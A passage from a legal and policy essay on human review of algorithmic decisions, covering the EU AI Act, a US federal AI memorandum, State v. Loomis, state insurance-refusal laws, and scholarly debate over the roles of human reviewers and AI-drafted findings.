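Article 14 also requires systems to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company can print a warning on the screen, but the agency decides whether an examiner must finish 40 claims a day. Awareness also does little to prevent the other mistakes that reviewers make. The radiologists described earlier knew what the AI's predictions were based on and still misused them.

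In the United States, federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The rules therefore still apply when an official signs off on the decision. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, train the staff who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. Testing before use could reveal that officials can't spot the system's errors, but each agency judges what oversight is suitable.

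### Sentences and insurance claims

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American ruling on a judge's use of a risk score. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, and the judge cited his scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the tool's secret formula and that a score based on other people denied him an individual sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider the scores if they receive written warnings about the tool's limitations, do not treat the scores as "determinative", and explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

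The ban on determinative scores is hard to apply. If a judge would impose the same sentence without the score, the score has no effect. If the judge is undecided and the score settles the matter, it has determined the result, just as a witness's testimony might. The court presumably meant that a score should never be enough by itself. But a judge can satisfy that rule by listing the defendant's convictions, which the score may already take into account. The warnings also don't tell the judge how much weight to give the score.

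Several states have passed laws to stop health insurers from refusing care without a doctor properly considering the patient. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Under Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review each refusal based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. In California, since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and any AI involved must take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Texas goes further and bars insurers from using automated systems to make such refusals, even in part.

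These laws require a person for refusals but let insurers automate approvals. That makes sense when insurers gain from wrongful refusals and already have good reason to look for wrongful approvals. The word "solely" is again difficult to apply. A medical director who reads an AI's recommendation and then an AI's summary of the patient's records may have no evidence independent of the AI. To get it, the director would have to read the original records, at least where the summary and the treating doctor disagree.

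| What the reviewer needs | Which rules require it |
|---|---|
| Presence | All of them in some form, though UK law often requires a person only after the decision and on request |
| Authority to override | The AI Act, the European guidelines on Article 22, and *Loomis*, which expects judges to disagree with scores where necessary |
| Competence | The AI Act and the federal memorandum (training), and the state insurance laws (medical qualifications) |
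| Time | None sets a minimum, although the AI Act's "support" could include it |
| Access to evidence | The European guidelines expressly, and Arizona's duty of individual review by implication |
| Stated reasons | *Loomis*, for factors other than the score; the AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation of the AI's role |

Time is the most important omission, because officials need it to use everything else on the list. A regulator could require agencies to publish how long reviews take and how many cases each reviewer handles, which would have revealed an average review time of 1.2 seconds. A fixed minimum would be cruder, since some refusals are obvious and others take an hour to review.

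### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green collected 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, of which 23 were enacted or proposed laws. Some restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask, and that because legislators assume they can, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and software companies shift blame for errors onto front-line staff. *Loomis* fits this description well, because the court acknowledged studies suggesting that COMPAS might classify minority offenders unfairly and relied on warnings and the judge's discretion to deal with that risk.

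Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and present evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that the proposed oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted, the agency should not use it even with a human reviewer. The agency would then publish its justification and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

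Call workers in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores, and Colorado's child-protection teams seem to have improved on the scores they were given. A reviewer who misses most of an algorithm's errors still reduces the total number of errors if more than half of their overrides are right. If a rule requires human review but nobody checks whether the agency's officials meet that standard, the review may do good or harm. This supports Green's demand for evidence more than it supports dropping human review, and Green doesn't propose leaving decisions to algorithms alone.

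The claim that human oversight legitimises bad tools is harder to test, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without it. They might have rejected the tools, as Green hopes, or allowed full automation, as Michigan did for many of its fraud findings.

Advance approval also has limits. It could have stopped Australia's income averaging, whose design was wrong. It would be less likely to catch a database fault like Allegheny County's, and it can't catch one claimant's misfiled payslip. Public approval may not protect unpopular groups either, since voters may support a tool whose errors fall mainly on defendants or benefit claimants. An agency therefore needs to justify the tool beforehand and keep checking it afterwards, with random comparisons and officials who can correct individual files.

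### What is the human there to do?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, also think that lawmakers add people to automated systems carelessly, although they disagree among themselves about how good people and algorithms are at making decisions. They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists that engineers once made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they assume that combining a person with an algorithm automatically gives the system the strengths of both. For example, a legislator might add a person because an algorithm handles unusual cases badly and people can be flexible, but that person may lose their flexibility when they have 12 minutes for each claim and a screen that shows only a score.

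Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a person might fill. Applied to a benefits office, they would look something like this:

| Role | What the person would do in a benefits office |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Find wrong, biased or unsuitable recommendations |
| Resilience | Keep payments going when the software fails |
| Justificatory | Explain why a refusal follows from the rules |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person and listen to them |
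| Accountability | Bear responsibility for the decision |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or serve as a sign that someone has addressed the problem |
| Friction | Slow the process down so that errors spread less quickly |
| Warm body | Keep a job that software might otherwise replace |
| Interface | Help the claimant use the system |

These roles need different people and working conditions. An examiner who corrects errors needs the records and practice at reading them, whereas someone who helps claimants use the system needs patience and a way to talk to them by phone. The roles can also conflict, because an examiner who is also there to take the blame for bad decisions will hesitate to correct the algorithm.

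Crootof and colleagues recommend that a law specify the human reviewer's role and then regulate the whole system, including the technology, the staff and the organisation. They take examples from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and cite the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. The final Act improves on the draft by requiring reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support, but it still gives every reviewer much the same tasks.

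Naming the reviewer's role also makes it possible to tell whether a rule works. If Arizona's medical directors are there to correct errors, the state can plant files with wrong recommendations and count how many the directors catch. That test would be of little use if the directors are there to give patients someone to hold responsible.

### Why want a human if the algorithm is more accurate?

If an algorithm decides benefit claims more accurately than any official, American constitutional law gives a claimant only limited grounds for demanding a human decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court weighed the claimant's interest and the errors that extra procedure would prevent against the cost to the government. A hearing that adds errors is hard to justify under this test. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq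 concludes that people have a stronger claim to a well-calibrated machine decision than to a human one. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable, but holds that decisions involving ethical judgement and individual context need a person.

One argument for having a person decide is that people want to be heard by someone who can respond. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, and that the person deciding must state the reasons and the evidence. A mother whom a child welfare agency suspects of neglect may want to explain herself to someone who understands what losing a child would mean, even if her explanation changes nothing. If she is given reasons, she can check whether the agency followed the law and argue back if it didn't. She can also question or complain about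 an official, and a superior can discipline an official but not an algorithm.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same judgement. A judge who sends people to prison could in principle stand trial under the same law, but an algorithm could not. Many officials, however, have little real chance of changing places with the people they judge. A well-paid judge, for example, is unlikely ever to apply for food stamps. And being subject to the same criminal law as everyone else did not stop the judges in Virginia from giving Black defendants longer sentences.

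These considerations must be weighed against accuracy. If human hearings lead to 20 more wrongful refusals in every 1,000 claims, 20 families lose money they are entitled to so that everyone can have a human decision. It would be hard to tell those families that the procedure respected their dignity. The argument for a human decision is much stronger when it reduces accuracy only slightly, or when the question has no accurate answer for an algorithm to find, such as how much mercy a 19-year-old deserves.

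### What an official who always defers can offer

When an official always follows the algorithm, a conversation with a claimant isn't a hearing unless what the claimant says can affect the result. It is a hearing if the official can correct the file and run the algorithm again. A claimant who shows that a payslip belongs to someone else then gets a different decision, even though the official hasn't overridden the algorithm. This works only for facts that the algorithm can take into account, so the official can't grant an exception that the software doesn't recognise.

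The official can also pass on the program's reasons. When a tax credit has fixed income limits, those reasons are complete and a clerk can explain them. But when an official follows a risk score, the true reason for the decision is that the algorithm recommended it, so a letter telling the claimant "I considered all the circumstances" is false.

Such an official can take the blame, but if the agency expects its staff to follow every recommendation, they can't fairly answer for decisions they had no real power to change. The agency head who chose the algorithm and told staff to follow it can answer for that choice, and claimants would be better served by that person's name on the letter. The argument about judgement by equals fails almost completely here, because being subject to the same law can't influence officials' decisions if they don't make them.

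An official who considers the evidence and nearly always agrees with the algorithm can still offer a hearing, reasons and someone accountable for the decision, so long as the right evidence would have changed it. A legal minimum override rate would therefore be a poor way to guarantee meaningful review, and it would force officials to overturn correct decisions.

### Findings that AI drafts and an official signs

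Courts reviewing agency decisions usually give weight to an official's findings of fact. In American disability cases, for example, a court must accept a finding supported by "substantial evidence", even if the judge would have decided differently. One justification is that the official has experience with such cases, heard the claimant and studied the record. That justification fails if a language model wrote the findings and the official merely signed them, even if the findings are right.

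American courts have faced a similar problem with findings that lawyers draft for judges. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised judges who copy the winning side's draft word for word, but still treated the findings as the judge's own. The judge there had first announced the outline of the decision, and the losing side had been able to respond to the proposed findings. In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), however, a state judge had adopted a draft by the state's lawyers that the prisoner's lawyers had no chance to answer and that described evidence from a witness who did not exist. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to reconsider whether those findings deserved deference.

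AI drafts can go wrong in the same way. In October 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI in drafting court orders that contained serious errors. Both judges had withdrawn the orders.

Courts often cannot tell whether an official considered the evidence. The Supreme Court declared in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear", although assistants may sift and analyse the evidence first. But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court ruled that judges should not normally question an official about how he reached his decision. An official who signs 200 drafts a day therefore gets much the same benefit of the doubt as one who studies each file. This rule was easier to defend when somebody on the staff had to read the file to write the draft.

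Well-written reasons used to be some evidence of careful thought. A language model can now write a competent explanation for either granting or refusing the same claim, so good prose is a much weaker sign that anyone weighed the evidence. Agencies should therefore disclose when AI drafted a finding, and keep the original draft, the official's changes and a log of the documents the official opened. They could also let the claimant respond to the draft before the official signs it, as the losing side could in *Anderson*. A court could then defer as usual where the record shows that the official examined the evidence on the disputed point, and otherwise send the case back. The log is imperfect evidence because officials can open documents without reading them, but if nobody opened a file, that is fairly conclusive evidence that the official didn't examine it.

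Even if an agency's AI is more accurate than its officials ever were, a low average error rate isn't a good enough reason for a court to uphold a finding that no official has checked, because the claims that reach a court aren't typical. Suppose an agency refuses 50,000 claims, and 1,000 (2%) of those refusals are wrong. If half of the people it wrongly refused go to court, and 5% of the others do, the court will see 500 wrong refusals and 2,450 correct ones. The error rate among those cases is 17%, more than eight times the agency's average.
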